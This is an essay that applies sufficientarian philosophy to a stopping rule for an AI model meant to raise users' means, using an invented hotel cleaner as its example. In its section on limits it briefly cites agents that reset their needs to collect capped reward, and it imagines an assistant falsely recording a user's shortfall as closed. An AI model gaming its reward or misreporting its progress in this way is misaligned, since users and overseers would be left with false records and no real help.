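# Sufficiency thresholds as a stopping rule for AI that improves people's means

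## Beneficence through means, and the idea of having enough

A sufficiency threshold is the level of something valuable, such as income or well-being, at which a person counts as having enough. Sufficientarianism is the family of views in moral and political philosophy that give special importance to people having enough. The modern debate starts from Harry Frankfurt, who in 1987 proposed a doctrine of sufficiency as an alternative to economic equality, and Roger Crisp, who in 2003 proposed that the compassion of an impartial spectator should set the threshold. Both wrote about people and societies, but the idea of enough also suggests a way to limit an artificial intelligence (AI) whose job is to do people good. Such an AI could increase its users' means, which here are income, opportunity and security, things useful for almost any plan of life. Under a stopping rule, it would bring each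 user up to a threshold of means and then stop trying to add more.

No author found so far states the whole rule. Its parts come from two literatures that developed separately. Philosophers worked out what "enough" might mean, mostly with citizens and governments in mind. Computer scientists worked on programs that satisfice, meaning they choose an option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), for example, describes a method for making a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) maximize one quality of its answers while keeping the others above acceptable levels. These thresholds apply to the model's answers, not to how well people's lives are going.

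Some papers connect the two. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, state sufficiency as a rule for a public agency, which gives a client the resource if and only if the client's stock is below the required minimum. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) scores an algorithm's results by the share of people above the threshold. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026), a formal study, treats AI as a possible cause of the unemployment that a sufficiency policy might have to address. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, come closest to combining the two. They want AI to serve an economy that aims at enough for all instead of endless growth, and they recommend satisficing as the way to do it. But their subject is the whole economy,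 and they expressly deny that satisficing amounts to "stopping optimisation once minima are met". They mean meeting several thresholds at once, none of which can substitute for another, without pushing any single aim to an extreme.

### Why aim at means

The obvious targets for a benevolent AI are making people happy and satisfying their preferences, but people disagree about whether happiness is what makes a life good. A nun, a mountaineer and a father working two jobs to keep his daughter at university might each value something else more, and an assistant that maximized their good moods would work against at least one of them.

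*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons to doubt that relying on each person's own preferences avoids this problem. People construct their preferences out of reasons and values, often as they go along, and the results change over time and between settings, so it is unclear which of them an assistant should satisfy. A single reward number also assumes that values can be put on a common scale, which is hard to do for some of them. Finally, an assistant has to infer preferences from behaviour, and the paper cites a result that even favouring simpler models of human decision-making cannot rule out the hypothesis that people act to *frustrate* their preferences.

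An assistant that increases people's means can leave much of this open. Money buys the mountaineer time off and pays the father's fees. A wider choice of jobs and protection against a bad year are useful to both. Political philosophers know the idea from John Rawls, whose "primary goods" are things people want whatever else they want.

Computer scientists have also proposed helping people by increasing their means. In *AvE* (2020), Yuqing Du and colleagues imagine a person whose path down a hallway is blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person through, or it could clear a path and let them walk. They train assistants to increase a person's empowerment, roughly the influence that the person's actions have on what happens next, without telling the assistant where the person is trying to go. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025),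 Heitzig and Potham measure more directly how many goals a person could reach, and how reliably. A person who can choose with certainty among *k* outcomes has log₂ *k* bits of power, so two certain options give one bit and eight give three. In all five training runs of their test, a robot with no information about the human's goal fetched a key, unlocked a door and then moved out of the way. The world was a small grid with one human in it, so the test shows little more than that the calculation can produce helpful behaviour.

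Means are not perfectly neutral, though. The nun may have taken a vow of poverty. People also differ in how much good they get out of the same resources, which Kuppler and colleagues set aside to keep their rules simple. And some means give people power over others. Rondel (2016), in *Egalitarians, sufficientarians, and mathematicians*, points out that money in a market society buys many other goods, from a better school for one's children to influence over an election. So the case for means is comparative, because they serve most views of what makes a life good and an assistant can act on them while knowing much less about its user.

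### What happens without a limit

Suppose the assistant simply maximizes its users' means. An hour spent on a property investor's tax affairs brings him $5,000, while an hour spent on a cleaner's unclaimed benefits brings her $300. An assistant that adds up dollars works for the investor until his affairs yield less than $300 an hour, which may never happen.

Whether that is a waste depends on how much the investor gains from the money. O'Neill and colleagues report it as a finding of their field that extra income does little for well-being once people have met their needs. Frankfurt did not think that money always brings less as one gets more of it. According to Rondel, he noted that goods can be worth more together than apart, as with buttered popcorn, and that some people get far more out of a given level of consumption than others do. These points hardly show that the investor gains much,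 but they make "gains little" a tendency, which an assistant cannot infer from a bank balance. The problem also does not by itself require a stopping rule. Heitzig and Potham use an objective that gives more weight to gains for people with little power, and their robot will usually split a resource equally between two people. The objective sets no level at which the robot has done enough.

An assistant whose target is recorded monthly income can also hit it by talking the user into a second night job that wrecks her health, or by arranging a loan that shows up as a deposit. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once it becomes a target. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know in advance when further optimization will start to do damage, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on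 how hard it optimizes.

A threshold is one such limit, and it gives partial protection at best. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports experiments with a capped reward. The artificial agent has needs, somewhat like hunger, and earns reward by relieving them. Its total reward over an episode equals its need at the start minus its need at the end, so the total can never exceed the starting need. Agents still learned, on more than one task, to use an action that reset their needs directly. An assistant with a stopping rule could go wrong in the same way, by recording a shortfall as closed when it isn't. In one respect that would be worse than gaming by a maximizer, because the assistant would then stop, leaving the user with a false record and no further help.

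The third difficulty is that some goods cannot go to everyone. A positional good is one whose worth to its holder depends on how much of it others have. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) gives the everyday example of people using AI to polish résumés and compete for limited places in education or work, where helping one user may disadvantage a rival.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, observed something close to this on Freelancer.com, an online market for short jobs. In April 2023 the site gave some of its paying members a tool that writes cover letters tailored to the job advertisement. The average job in their data drew about 51 bids. Access to the tool made letters better tailored and may have raised a worker's chance of a callback by about 5 percent, though that estimate is not robust. Across the market, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks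 fell by 52 percent, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers turned to workers' past reputations instead, which may favour established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages. GPT-4 came out a month before the tool, so the tool may not explain the whole fall in the correlation, but the pattern is what one would expect if a well-tailored letter helps mainly when others lack one.

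An AI that empowers its user can harm third parties even without a competing AI. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 random grid layouts. In 27 to 56 percent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, an assistant that maximized the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant would have. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stayed on the goal for the rest of the episode. When the assistant instead maximized the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander did much better and the user did worse.

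A stopping rule would reduce some of the pressure in such cases, since an assistant would stop pushing for more once its user had enough. It would not help two users below the threshold who want the same job. If the threshold rises with what other people have, even users who had enough may have to compete again.

### The stopping rule, and one run of it

For each user, the assistant does the following.

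1. It measures the user's level of income, opportunity and security.
2. For each of these it computes the shortfall, which is the threshold minus the user's level, or zero if the user has reached the threshold.
3. While any shortfall is above zero, it looks for permitted ways to reduce it and, with the user's agreement, acts on them.
4. When every shortfall is zero, it ends its own efforts to increase the user's means.

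Ines, an invented user, cleans hotel rooms. Her assistant's designers have set the income threshold at $2,400 a month after tax. The opportunity threshold is ten job openings within an hour's travel that she qualifies for and that pay at least that much. The security threshold is savings equal to three months of essential spending. Ines takes home $1,900 a month, qualifies for four such openings, and has saved $800, which would cover half a month of her essential spending of $1,600 a month. Her shortfalls are therefore $500 a month in income, six openings, and two and a half months of savings.

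The assistant finds a housing allowance she has never claimed, worth $180 a month. That brings her to $2,080 and cuts the income shortfall to $320. It also finds a free evening course in reservation software, and the certificate qualifies her for eight more openings. She now qualifies for twelve, so the opportunity shortfall is zero. She takes a front-desk job at $2,450. The allowance lapses, but she is over the income threshold without it. At her request, the assistant sets up a transfer of $400 a month into savings, and ten months later the account holds $4,800, or three months of essential spending. All three shortfalls are now zero, so the assistant closes its job search.

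The following week, a hotel across town advertises a similar post at $2,900. A maximizing assistant would have drafted an application overnight, but Ines's assistant does nothing on its own initiative. The rule limits only the assistant's efforts, so she can still apply and get as rich as she likes. If she later loses her job and the assistant is still measuring her means, it will find a new shortfall and start work again.

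### Enough, equality and priority

Sufficientarians usually hold two separable claims. The positive thesis is that it is especially important to bring people up to the threshold. The negative thesis is that distribution no longer matters above the threshold. Rondel observes that only the negative thesis directly challenges egalitarians, since nearly all of them agree that it is bad for people to have too little. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, notes that some sufficientarians replace the negative thesis with a milder claim, that our reasons to benefit people change once they have enough.

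The main rival to both equality and sufficiency is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, at every level. The table shows four possible outcomes for three people, in units of means, with a threshold of 10. The last column adds the square roots of the three numbers, one simple way to give more weight to gains for people who have less.

| Amir | Bea | Carl | Gap between richest and poorest | Total shortfall | Sum of square roots |
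|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10.8 |
| 9 | 16 | 25 | 16 | 1 | 12.0 |

A strict egalitarian, who looks only at how equal the outcome is, chooses 9, 9, 9, even though all three people would have more under 10, 10, 16. This choice prompts what philosophers call the levelling-down objection, which Kuppler and colleagues illustrate with an egalitarian who prefers (1, 1) to (1, 10). A prioritarian using these weights chooses 9, 16, 25, because the large gains to Bea and Carl outweigh the one unit that Amir lacks. Much steeper weights would reverse that choice. A sufficientarian who holds both theses wants nobody below 10, and so accepts either of the middle rows. Carl has four more units in one of those rows than in the other. The egalitarian counts the extra units against that row, the prioritarian counts them in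 its favour, and the sufficientarian considers them irrelevant to the justice of the distribution.

The difference affects when an AI stops helping someone. Under a prioritarian objective, Carl's next unit always has some value, however small, so an assistant with time to spare keeps working for him. Under an egalitarian objective, the stopping point depends on what everyone else has. Sufficiency at least provides a level at which an assistant could stop helping one user without considering the others.

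It does not follow that the assistant *should* stop there. The negative thesis concerns distribution, so someone could accept it and still think that more is better than less above the threshold, no matter who gets it. That person would want the assistant to send Ines's application to the hotel across town. To justify stopping, one must also hold that extra means have little or no moral weight once people have enough, that the assistant's effort would do more good elsewhere, or that continued pushing causes the sort of damage that Maier and colleagues and Yang and colleagues worry about.

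### What a designer has to settle

Ines's story depends on choices made by the assistant's designers. They counted openings within an hour's travel, but could have counted qualifications or hours free of work. They also chose where to set the thresholds. With an income threshold of $2,000, the housing allowance alone would have closed her income shortfall, and the assistant would have had no income-based reason to look for a better-paid job.

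Ines also had the assistant's whole attention. When thousands of users are below the threshold and there isn't enough help for all of them, designers must decide who comes first, and the answer may depend on the good in question. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* uses the example of a patient whom one pill will cure but half a pill will not, so help counts only if it reaches the threshold. Income is different, because closing half of Ines's $500 gap would still have paid some bills.

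If the designers apply the rule as written, the assistant goes from full effort at $2,399 to none at the $2,400 threshold. They also have to specify what it does above the threshold when Ines finds the advertisement herself and asks for help with the letter. And they need an agent that stops once it reaches its target. One that maximizes its confidence that Ines has enough could keep adding to her savings for years, in case it had measured them wrongly.

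## Why having enough could be a reason to stop: Frankfurt and Crisp

When Ines's three shortfalls reached zero, her assistant ended its job search, and a week later it did not act on a job that paid $450 a month more than she was earning. Defending this requires a reason why extra means matter less, or stop mattering, once a person has enough. Frankfurt looked for that reason in what the person herself wants, and Crisp in what a fair-minded outsider would feel about her.

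### Frankfurt on contentment

In "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987), Frankfurt argued that people who object to the economic contrast between the very poor and the very rich are usually troubled because the poor have too little, not because the rich have more. Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt’s “Doctrine of Sufficiency” Sufficient?*, notes that egalitarians rarely mind the large gap between the rich and the upper middle class, which supports this reading.

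Frankfurt concluded that economic inequality would be "of no moral consequence" in a society where nobody had too little. When he restated the view in *On Inequality* (2015), he wrote that it would be "of no special or deliberate concern". That is a weaker claim, since equality could deserve no special concern and still be worth having.

"Enough" can mean that a limit has been reached or that a standard has been met. A lift has enough people in it when one more would be dangerous. A cook has enough eggs when she has the three her recipe calls for, though a fourth would do no harm. Frankfurt meant enough money in the second sense. On his view, a person has enough when he is content with what he has, or when it would be reasonable for him to be content, so that he can't fairly blame whatever is wrong with his life on a lack of money. This takes much more than survival. "People are not generally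 content with living on the brink," Frankfurt wrote. How much is enough also depends on a person's aims and circumstances.

A contented person may still like the idea of having more. She might gladly take a raise, and it might make her happier, but she has no active interest in getting more.

This gives Ines's assistant a reason to stop taking the initiative. While she was short of money, its search helped her with something she was trying to do. Once she is content, it would be searching for the sake of an aim she no longer has. But the assistant still has no reason to refuse if she finds the advertisement herself and asks for help with the letter. Refusing might make sense if enough were a limit, but Frankfurt denied that it was. Her request may even be a sign that the designers set the threshold too low for her.

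The reason is weaker, though, when a machine does the searching. People who are content with their income often leave it alone because seeking more would take up their evenings and attention. Chung describes them as willing to have more if they can get it without significant cost. An assistant could do most of the work overnight, and if Ines would be glad of the extra $450, her lack of active interest is little reason not to let it try.

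Frankfurt also argued that a preoccupation with economic equality harms people by drawing their attention away from what they themselves care about and what would satisfy them. An assistant that showed Ines a better-paid job every morning could have much the same effect, even though it never compared her with anyone. That is a reason for it to stop making suggestions, but not to stop a search whose results she sees only when she asks for them.

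Turning Frankfurt's arguments into a stopping rule for AI goes beyond anything he claimed, and he might have resisted it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *On Inequality*, he insisted that his arguments had no political implications and that he aimed only to clarify concepts.

### Chung's objection

Frankfurt also proposed that when there isn't enough to go round, things should be distributed so that as many people as possible have enough. In his example, ten people need five units each to live and only forty units exist, so everyone would die if the units were shared equally. His proposal looks obviously better because it seems to save eight people.

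Chung points out that it doesn't. Five units keep a person alive but don't make anyone content, and contentment is what Frankfurt means by enough. Chung supposes that the ten people would each need between 6 and 12 units to be content. Making as many of them content as possible means giving the six who are easiest to satisfy 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 units. That uses up all forty, so the other four die, two of whom could have lived if the supplies had been used to keep as many people as possible alive.

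Chung's second case comes from Thomas Nagel, and Frankfurt had used it to support his own view. A family has one healthy, happy child and one with a painful disability. If they move to the city, the disabled child will get better care and be less miserable, though still not happy, and the healthy child will find life disagreeable. If they move to the suburbs, the healthy child will thrive and the disabled child will go without that care. Nagel favoured the city because the disabled child's needs are more urgent. Frankfurt replied that they are urgent because the child doesn't have enough, not because the child has less than a sibling. Yet if the aim is to have as many contented children as possible, the suburbs are the better choice, since one child would be content there and neither would be in the city.

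One could add a lower threshold at survival and give it priority. This saves the eight people in the shortage but makes no difference to the family, because the disabled child would survive in either place without being content. Chung argues that to recommend the city, the doctrine has to give more weight to gains for worse-off people even when those gains lift nobody over a threshold. That would more or less turn it into prioritarianism, which inherently leans towards equality. This is awkward because Frankfurt devised the doctrine as an alternative to equality.

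The objection seriously weakens the idea of counting people who have enough. It weakens Frankfurt's account of contentment much less, since that account concerns people who already have enough. A designer could accept everything Chung says about people below the threshold, give priority to the worst off among them, and still hold that Ines's assistant may stop. Crisp holds roughly this view about people below the threshold, though he argues for it differently.

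### Crisp and the fine wine

In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Crisp (2003) arrived at a threshold by looking for problems with prioritarianism. In his example, each level is an amount of welfare, meaning how good a life is for the person living it. Raising someone from level 1 to level 2 has a moral weight of 100, from 2 to 3 a weight of 99, and so on down to a weight of 1 for the step from 100 to 101.

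Suppose a benefactor can either relieve the pain of ten people, raising each from level 1 to 51, or give 15,000 people an excellent chocolate, raising each from 98 to 99. On these weights, the pain relief scores 37,750 and the chocolates score 45,000. Changing the weights doesn't prevent this, because with enough recipients the chocolates will always score higher. A prioritarian can avoid the result by making the number of recipients count for less the better off they are.

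Crisp uses his Beverly Hills case to challenge that repair. Ten people, the Rich, are at level 80, and 10,000 people, the Super-rich, are at level 90. The benefactor can give fine wine to one group, raising each member by 2. The gift to the Rich is worth (21 + 20) × 10, or 410. (Crisp prints 390, but the slip doesn't affect his argument.) If large numbers count for little enough among the very well off, the gift to the Super-rich will be worth less than 410, and the Rich will get the wine. Crisp finds this absurd. He adds that even if the groups were the same size, nothing would favour the Rich, who are worse off than the Super-rich but not badly off.

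His case for a threshold depends on that further claim. Without the repair, the gift to the Super-rich would be worth 210,000, and a prioritarian would give them the wine. The version with unequal numbers therefore shows only that one way of repairing prioritarianism can go wrong. The version with equal numbers does test whether priority ends at some point, but the intuition is hard to interpret. A reader who feels no inclination to favour the Rich may be right that there is no reason to, or may be failing to notice a very small reason.

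Crisp explains why priority would end by using Adam Smith's impartial spectator, who imagines herself in everyone's place and has no favourites. If her only other virtue is benevolence, she counts a unit of welfare the same whoever gets it, and so ranks outcomes as a utilitarian does. Crisp gives her compassion, which makes her care more about people the worse off they are. Compassion responds to a lack, and he thinks it ends once someone can live a sufficiently good life. He suggests that eighty years of high-quality life would be plenty.

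The result is Crisp's compassion principle. For people below the threshold, benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are, the more recipients there are, and the larger the benefits. Any non-trivial benefit to them has absolute priority over benefits to people above the threshold, so a modest gain for one person just below it outranks a huge gain for many people just above. No one above the threshold has priority over anyone else above it.

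Giving no priority to people above the threshold does not mean that helping them has no value. Crisp imagines a woman who is well above the threshold and has a severe headache. The spectator would be inclined to give her a painkiller if one were available, though Crisp classes this as benevolence and reserves compassion for the badly off. He says that compassion has no implications either way above the threshold, and he calls utilitarianism, which aims for as much welfare as possible, "one plausible view" of what to do there. An assistant built on compassion below the threshold and utilitarianism above it would help people below the threshold first. Once no one was left below it, the assistant would go back and draft Ines's application, provided the extra pay would do her any good. So compassion can settle whom to help first, but it cannot justify stopping on its own.

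Having enough also doesn't permanently remove a person from the spectator's concern. Crisp compares two situations. In one, there is a spare cinema ticket and two people who could have it. The first is usually at level 100 but is at 10 today because of a bad headache, and the second is always at 10. A compassionate spectator would give the ticket to the second. In the other situation, someone with an overall level of 100 is dying painfully over several days at level 5, and someone else is always at 30. Pain relief would raise the dying person to 25, while the same money would raise the other from 30 to 31. Here the spectator would help the dying person, even though that person has had the better life. Crisp concludes that the spectator has to consider both whole lives and the present moment. An assistant that permanently stopped assessing a user's needs once the user reached a threshold would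 consider neither.

### Temkin's daughters

In *Egalitarianism Defended*, Temkin (2003) first tried to explain away the Beverly Hills intuition. The names "Rich" and "Super-rich" make people think of money. An actor who earns $1 million a picture probably lives as well as one who earns $20 million, so a reader who sees no reason to favour the first may have forgotten that the Rich have worse lives by stipulation. An assistant that measures means could make the same mistake, since two users can be equally well off with very different bank balances, or unequally well off with the same balance.

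Temkin added that even an egalitarian could share the intuition. There are several plausible ways to measure how bad an inequality is, such as adding up how far people are from the median. In the real world, the Rich and the Super-rich are both far above the median, so by this measure a gain of 2 to a person in either group worsens the inequality by the same amount.

But he didn't think egalitarians should share it. In a world where millions of children die of preventable causes, he would rather neither group got the wine, even if the money could not be spent on the children instead. He argued that it is unfair that some people struggle to survive through no fault of their own while others enjoy extravagant luxuries, and that more luxuries make the unfairness worse. Fairness in this sense compares people with each other, so it still applies when everyone being compared has a good life.

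To test this without the distractions of wealth, Temkin imagined that his two daughters both have excellent lives, with close friends, rewarding work and good health. Andrea's life is slightly better in every respect, and on her weekly walk she always finds a $20 bill, a thrill that never wears off. Becky looks just as hard but finds nothing. If Temkin saw a bill on the path, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed and let Becky discover it. He agrees with Crisp that Becky's life does not call for compassion, but he would still favour her because she is worse off than her sister through no fault of her own.

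In *Egalitarianism and Compassion*, Crisp (2003) replied to Temkin that Beverly Hills is a world containing only the Rich and the Super-rich. He asks readers to imagine being a god who can rain wine on one group or the other. That world has no dying children, and Temkin's appeal to the median doesn't help him there, because equality does favour giving the wine to the Rich, which Crisp counts against equality.

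In the sisters' case, Crisp denies that Becky has a claim of justice to the money. He would still let her find it, because this would be kinder and do more good, since a first windfall is more exciting than yet another one. In his altered version of the story, Temkin sees the bill too late to steer Becky towards it and can't pick it up because he has a bad back. He can either kick it into a stream or let Andrea have it. If inequality is bad in itself, there is some reason to kick the bill into the stream, and Crisp can't accept that there is.

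Neither reply fully answers the example. Temkin stipulated that Andrea never loses the thrill, so the case still needs an answer when both sisters would enjoy the money equally. In the stream case, Temkin could say that fairness gives some reason to kick the bill away, but that the waste gives a better reason not to. The stream is no problem for a prioritarian, who would give the $20 to Becky if possible and otherwise to Andrea. The example may therefore support prioritarianism more than equality, although Temkin thinks prioritarians still need to explain *why* being worse off should matter when both people are so well off.

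Crisp and Temkin would both prefer that Becky find the money, though they disagree about whether fairness is one of the reasons. Their agreement matters for a stopping rule because both women have enough by any reasonable standard, yet neither philosopher suggests that someone who could arrange the windfall should stop caring whether it happens.

### Whether anything grounds the threshold

In his answer to Temkin, Crisp conceded that the compassion he has in mind is a "theorized" kind that tracks people's just claims, and that the spectator is a device for finding out what those claims are. Other critics took up this concession. Segall (2016), in *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, objects that the claims must then be what matters, and that compassion adds nothing. Crisp could reply that compassion is useful for identifying just claims, even if it isn't what grounds them. But he still has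 to explain what does ground them, and why they end once a person has a sufficiently good life.

Segall thinks nothing could explain it. He argues against telic sufficientarianism, the view that an *outcome* is better when people have enough. He sets the threshold at 20 and first asks for whom the outcome is better.

It can't be the person who gives the help and becomes more virtuous by doing so, because the outcome also improves when someone escapes poverty by striking gold. It can't simply be the person who receives the help, because a sufficientarian would give a spoonful of caviar to a hungry homeless man rather than a wealthy gourmet even if it did both men exactly the same amount of good. It can't be society as a whole either, because a sufficientarian prefers two people with welfare levels of 21 and 22 to two with 19 and 25, although the second pair has more welfare in total.

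Segall next imagines a patient, Bob, who is equally likely to have either of two conditions and must choose a treatment before tests show which. With the first condition he is at level 19, and treatment X would raise him to 21. With the second he is at 21, and treatment Y would raise him to 30. Each treatment works for only one condition, so X guarantees him 21, while Y gives him an even chance of 19 or 30, which averages 24.5. Y looks better for Bob, though Segall admits that a very cautious person might choose X. A sufficientarian who gives absolute priority to gains below the threshold has to choose X for him.

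Ines's assistant would face the same problem if it had to choose between a safe job just above her threshold and a gamble on a much better one. Gains above the threshold don't count under the stopping rule, so the assistant would choose the safe job even when the gamble is better for her on balance. A designer who thinks this is overprotective could leave the choice to Ines, but then the rule would no longer determine what counts as good for her.

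If sufficiency isn't always better for anyone, Segall argues, it must rest on an impersonal value, one that makes an outcome better apart from its effect on anyone's welfare. Egalitarians can appeal to fairness, and prioritarians can say that a unit of welfare is worth more when it goes to someone worse off. Segall considers five candidates for sufficiency. Virtue fails because choosing X for Bob isn't especially virtuous. Desert has nothing to do with the threshold. Autonomy matters to people below the threshold, but Segall doubts that it has any value apart from what it does for people's lives. The extra weight that prioritarians give to the worse off isn't tied to any particular level. Fairness would work only if someone could first explain why its demands end at the threshold, which was the original question.

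He allows that his argument doesn't affect *deontic* sufficientarianism, a view about what people owe each other. That exception matters here because a stopping rule tells an agent what to do rather than ranking states of the world. It can be right for an assistant to stop even if the world would be slightly better had it carried on, just as a lifeguard who has brought a swimmer safely ashore has no duty to teach him a better stroke. A designer who relies on this exception still has to explain where the assistant's duty comes from and why it extends only that far. The duty might come from the terms on which the user engaged the assistant.

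### Satiable values

Another response to Segall is that some values can be completely satisfied. Joseph Raz wrote in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that what matters is the hunger of the hungry, the need of the needy and the suffering of the ill. Once a person has eaten her fill, more food can't reduce her hunger any further, so the demand to relieve it has a natural end and nobody has to invent a threshold. Lasse Nielsen has since defended sufficiency by appeal to such satiable values.

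Segall considers Raz's remark and asks which fundamental value makes the principle satiable. He would say that relieving hunger is good because it improves people's lives, and lives can keep improving after hunger is relieved. The question is fair, but it assumes that the badness of hunger must reduce to something more general, which a defender of satiable values would dispute. Segall also drops freedom without discussion, although it is on the list of impersonal values from which he draws most of his candidates. Freedom from a particular evil, such as hunger or domination, seems like something a person can have completely.

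How far this helps depends on which of Ines's means we consider. If she could always find new work within three months, a fourth month's savings would add little protection if she lost her job, so this part of her security is nearly satiable. But the same savings would not last through a year of illness. Income is less satiable, because it pays both for heating, which she can have enough of, and for travel, which she could always do more of. As for opportunity, going from no suitable openings to ten may end her dependence on one bad employer, while going from ten to forty mostly improves her chance of finding a job she likes.

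So there may be several natural stopping points at different levels, and some means may have none. A rule with a separate threshold for each means fits this better than a single line between enough and not enough.

A larger difficulty is that satisfying one value doesn't satisfy the others. The loaf that can't reduce hunger may still give pleasure. If pleasure matters too and has no natural end, an assistant that tries to promote every value will find something else to do for Ines when her hunger is gone. Satiable values justify stopping altogether only if the assistant's job covers those values and no others. Many jobs are limited in this way. Firefighters leave when the fire is out, even though the family's life could still be better. But the limit then comes partly from the job description, so a designer has to defend the choice of job.

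### What the assistant may stop doing

Suppose an assistant with one free hour serves both Ines and a second user, Tomas, whose income is still $300 a month short. Under Crisp's principle, the assistant should spend the hour on Tomas, assuming that his lack of money puts his welfare below the threshold. It may give Ines no priority and leave her application undrafted for as long as Tomas needs the time. That permission ends when Tomas has enough too. If the assistant then follows the utilitarian view that Crisp finds plausible, it returns to the hotel's advertisement and keeps working for both users as long as either has anything to gain.

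On Frankfurt's account, Tomas makes no difference. Even if the assistant has nothing else to do, it may stop bringing Ines better-paid jobs because she isn't looking for one. It has to start again if she stops being content or asks it to.

Satiable values, which can be fully satisfied, allow an AI to stop adding to a person's savings once they cover the risks they are meant to cover, but don't give it a stopping point for her income or opportunities. A duty with a fixed extent would allow the AI to stop improving all three once it had done what it undertook to do, and any further help would be a favour.

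None of these grounds would justify the assistant in turning Ines away or working to keep her at $2,450. They also don't justify it in stopping its checks on how she is, because contentment can fade, a reserve can run out, and even Crisp's dying patient had enough for almost her whole life.

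## Income, opportunity and security: what is measured

Ines's assistant stopped its job search because its figures for her pay, job openings and savings had all reached their thresholds. An assistant can act only on figures like these, so it will stop too early or too late if they misrepresent the user's situation.

### What each figure leaves out

Income is the most familiar of the three. The UK's main poverty statistics appear in *Households Below Average Income* (2026), an annual release from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). DWP adjusts each household's disposable income for the number and kind of people who live on it. It classes everyone in the household as having a low income if the result is less than 60 percent of the median, the income of the person in the middle of the distribution.

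They do this both before and after subtracting housing costs, and the results can differ considerably. DWP's *Income Dynamics* (2026) follows the same people over several years. In the four survey rounds up to 2023–24, 7 percent of people in London had a persistently low income before housing costs, and 12 percent had one after them. Subtracting housing costs raised the figure for single adults with children from 15 to 27 percent. It lowered the figure for single women pensioners from 18 to 16 percent, presumably because many of them have paid off their homes. Ines's assistant tracks take-home pay, so it would record no change if her landlord raised the rent by $300.

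DWP is also developing a wider measure, Below Average Resources, which counts savings and subtracts costs that a family can't avoid. SPICe Spotlight (2024), a blog by researchers at the Scottish Parliament, reports that the change raises recorded poverty in households with high unavoidable costs, such as those with children, and lowers it among people with savings, such as pensioners. According to DWP's *Below Average Resources*, the measure does not yet subtract the cost of debt. It subtracts what parents spend on childcare, but a mother who turns down work because she can't afford a nursery has no bill to subtract. For a separate measure of deep material poverty, DWP asks families directly whether they can afford certain essential items, which picks up debt and high costs indirectly. An assistant could easily ask its user such questions.

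Income data also contain errors. The survey behind the British figures has long recorded less benefit income than the government's payment records show. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank, cites DWP analysis that put the missing amount at around £44 billion in 2022–23. The Office for Statistics Regulation warns that survey data with this gap can overstate poverty. An assistant with access to Ines's bank account would avoid this error but make others, such as missing her cash tips.

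Opportunity is harder to measure because it concerns what a person could do, most of which she will never do. The assistant can at least count job openings. But ten openings for the same night shift give Ines less choice than four different jobs would, and she may have almost no chance of getting some of the jobs she qualifies for.

A better figure might be her chance of finding suitable work within three months, which the assistant would have to predict. Kuppler and colleagues describe automated systems that already depend on such predictions, as when an employment agency estimates who will still be out of work six months after registering. The evidence for a prediction usually comes from other people. Suppose a certificate course in reservation software raised the share of hotel workers who found better jobs from 30 to 45 percent. The course might have helped only workers without office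 experience, in which case the average would mislead an assistant whose user had that experience.

*Combining distributive ethics and causal Inference* (2020) faces the same difficulty in studying how International Monetary Fund programmes affect poverty and health. On a strict sufficiency standard, a programme has an unfair effect if it pushes even one person below the threshold. Checking this requires estimating the programme's effect on each person, which is much harder than estimating its average effect.

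Savings are easy to check, but they are only one source of security. A civil servant with a permanent contract, generous sick pay and no savings may be more secure than Ines is with $4,800. Her savings balance also doesn't show how likely she is to need the money.

### One index or three thresholds

If a designer combined the three figures into one, an assistant could stop while a user was still below some of the thresholds. Suppose a user's income is 1.6 times its threshold, her opportunities are 0.7 times theirs and her security is 0.9 times its own. The average is 1.07, so an assistant that used the average would stop, although she falls short on both opportunity and security. The geometric mean (the cube root of the three scores multiplied together) is a common way to penalize uneven results, but it is 1.003 here, so the assistant would still stop.

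Whether stopping would be a mistake depends on what she can do with the extra income. On Ines's thresholds, these scores would mean take-home pay of $3,840 a month, seven suitable openings and savings of $4,320. The savings are $480 short, which she could cover from one month's pay. She can't as easily use her pay to find three more employers who would hire her. The average is therefore misleading about opportunity, while a separate threshold for savings exaggerates the importance of the gap in savings.

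In *Haves and Have-Nots*, Chambers and Ye (2023) work out what a designer has to believe to set a separate minimum for each good. The main condition is that if losing some of one good would leave a person without enough, no amount of another good can make up for the loss. They say this makes sense for food and clean water, but less sense for broccoli and cauliflower.

The condition is stronger than it looks. Suppose the designers think $2,400 a month with three months' savings is enough, and so is $2,000 a month with a year's savings. Someone with $2,400 and three months' savings then has her income cut to $2,000. If that left her without enough, the condition would rule out making up for it with savings, which contradicts the designers' view that $2,000 with a year's savings is enough. To keep the condition, they would have to accept that $2,000 with only three months' savings is enough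 too. If they find that too little, they think savings can partly replace income, and they can't express that view with a single minimum for each good.

*Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* avoids this problem without returning to an average. The designers list several alternative combinations, and a person has enough if she matches or exceeds at least one of them in every respect. Ines's list could contain both of the combinations above, each with a requirement of ten job openings. Extra savings could then make up for lower pay, but no amount of money would make up for having nowhere else to work. A further combination could count a retired surgeon as having enough if he has savings for thirty years but qualifies for no openings, whereas under three separate minimums his assistant would keep looking for jobs for him.

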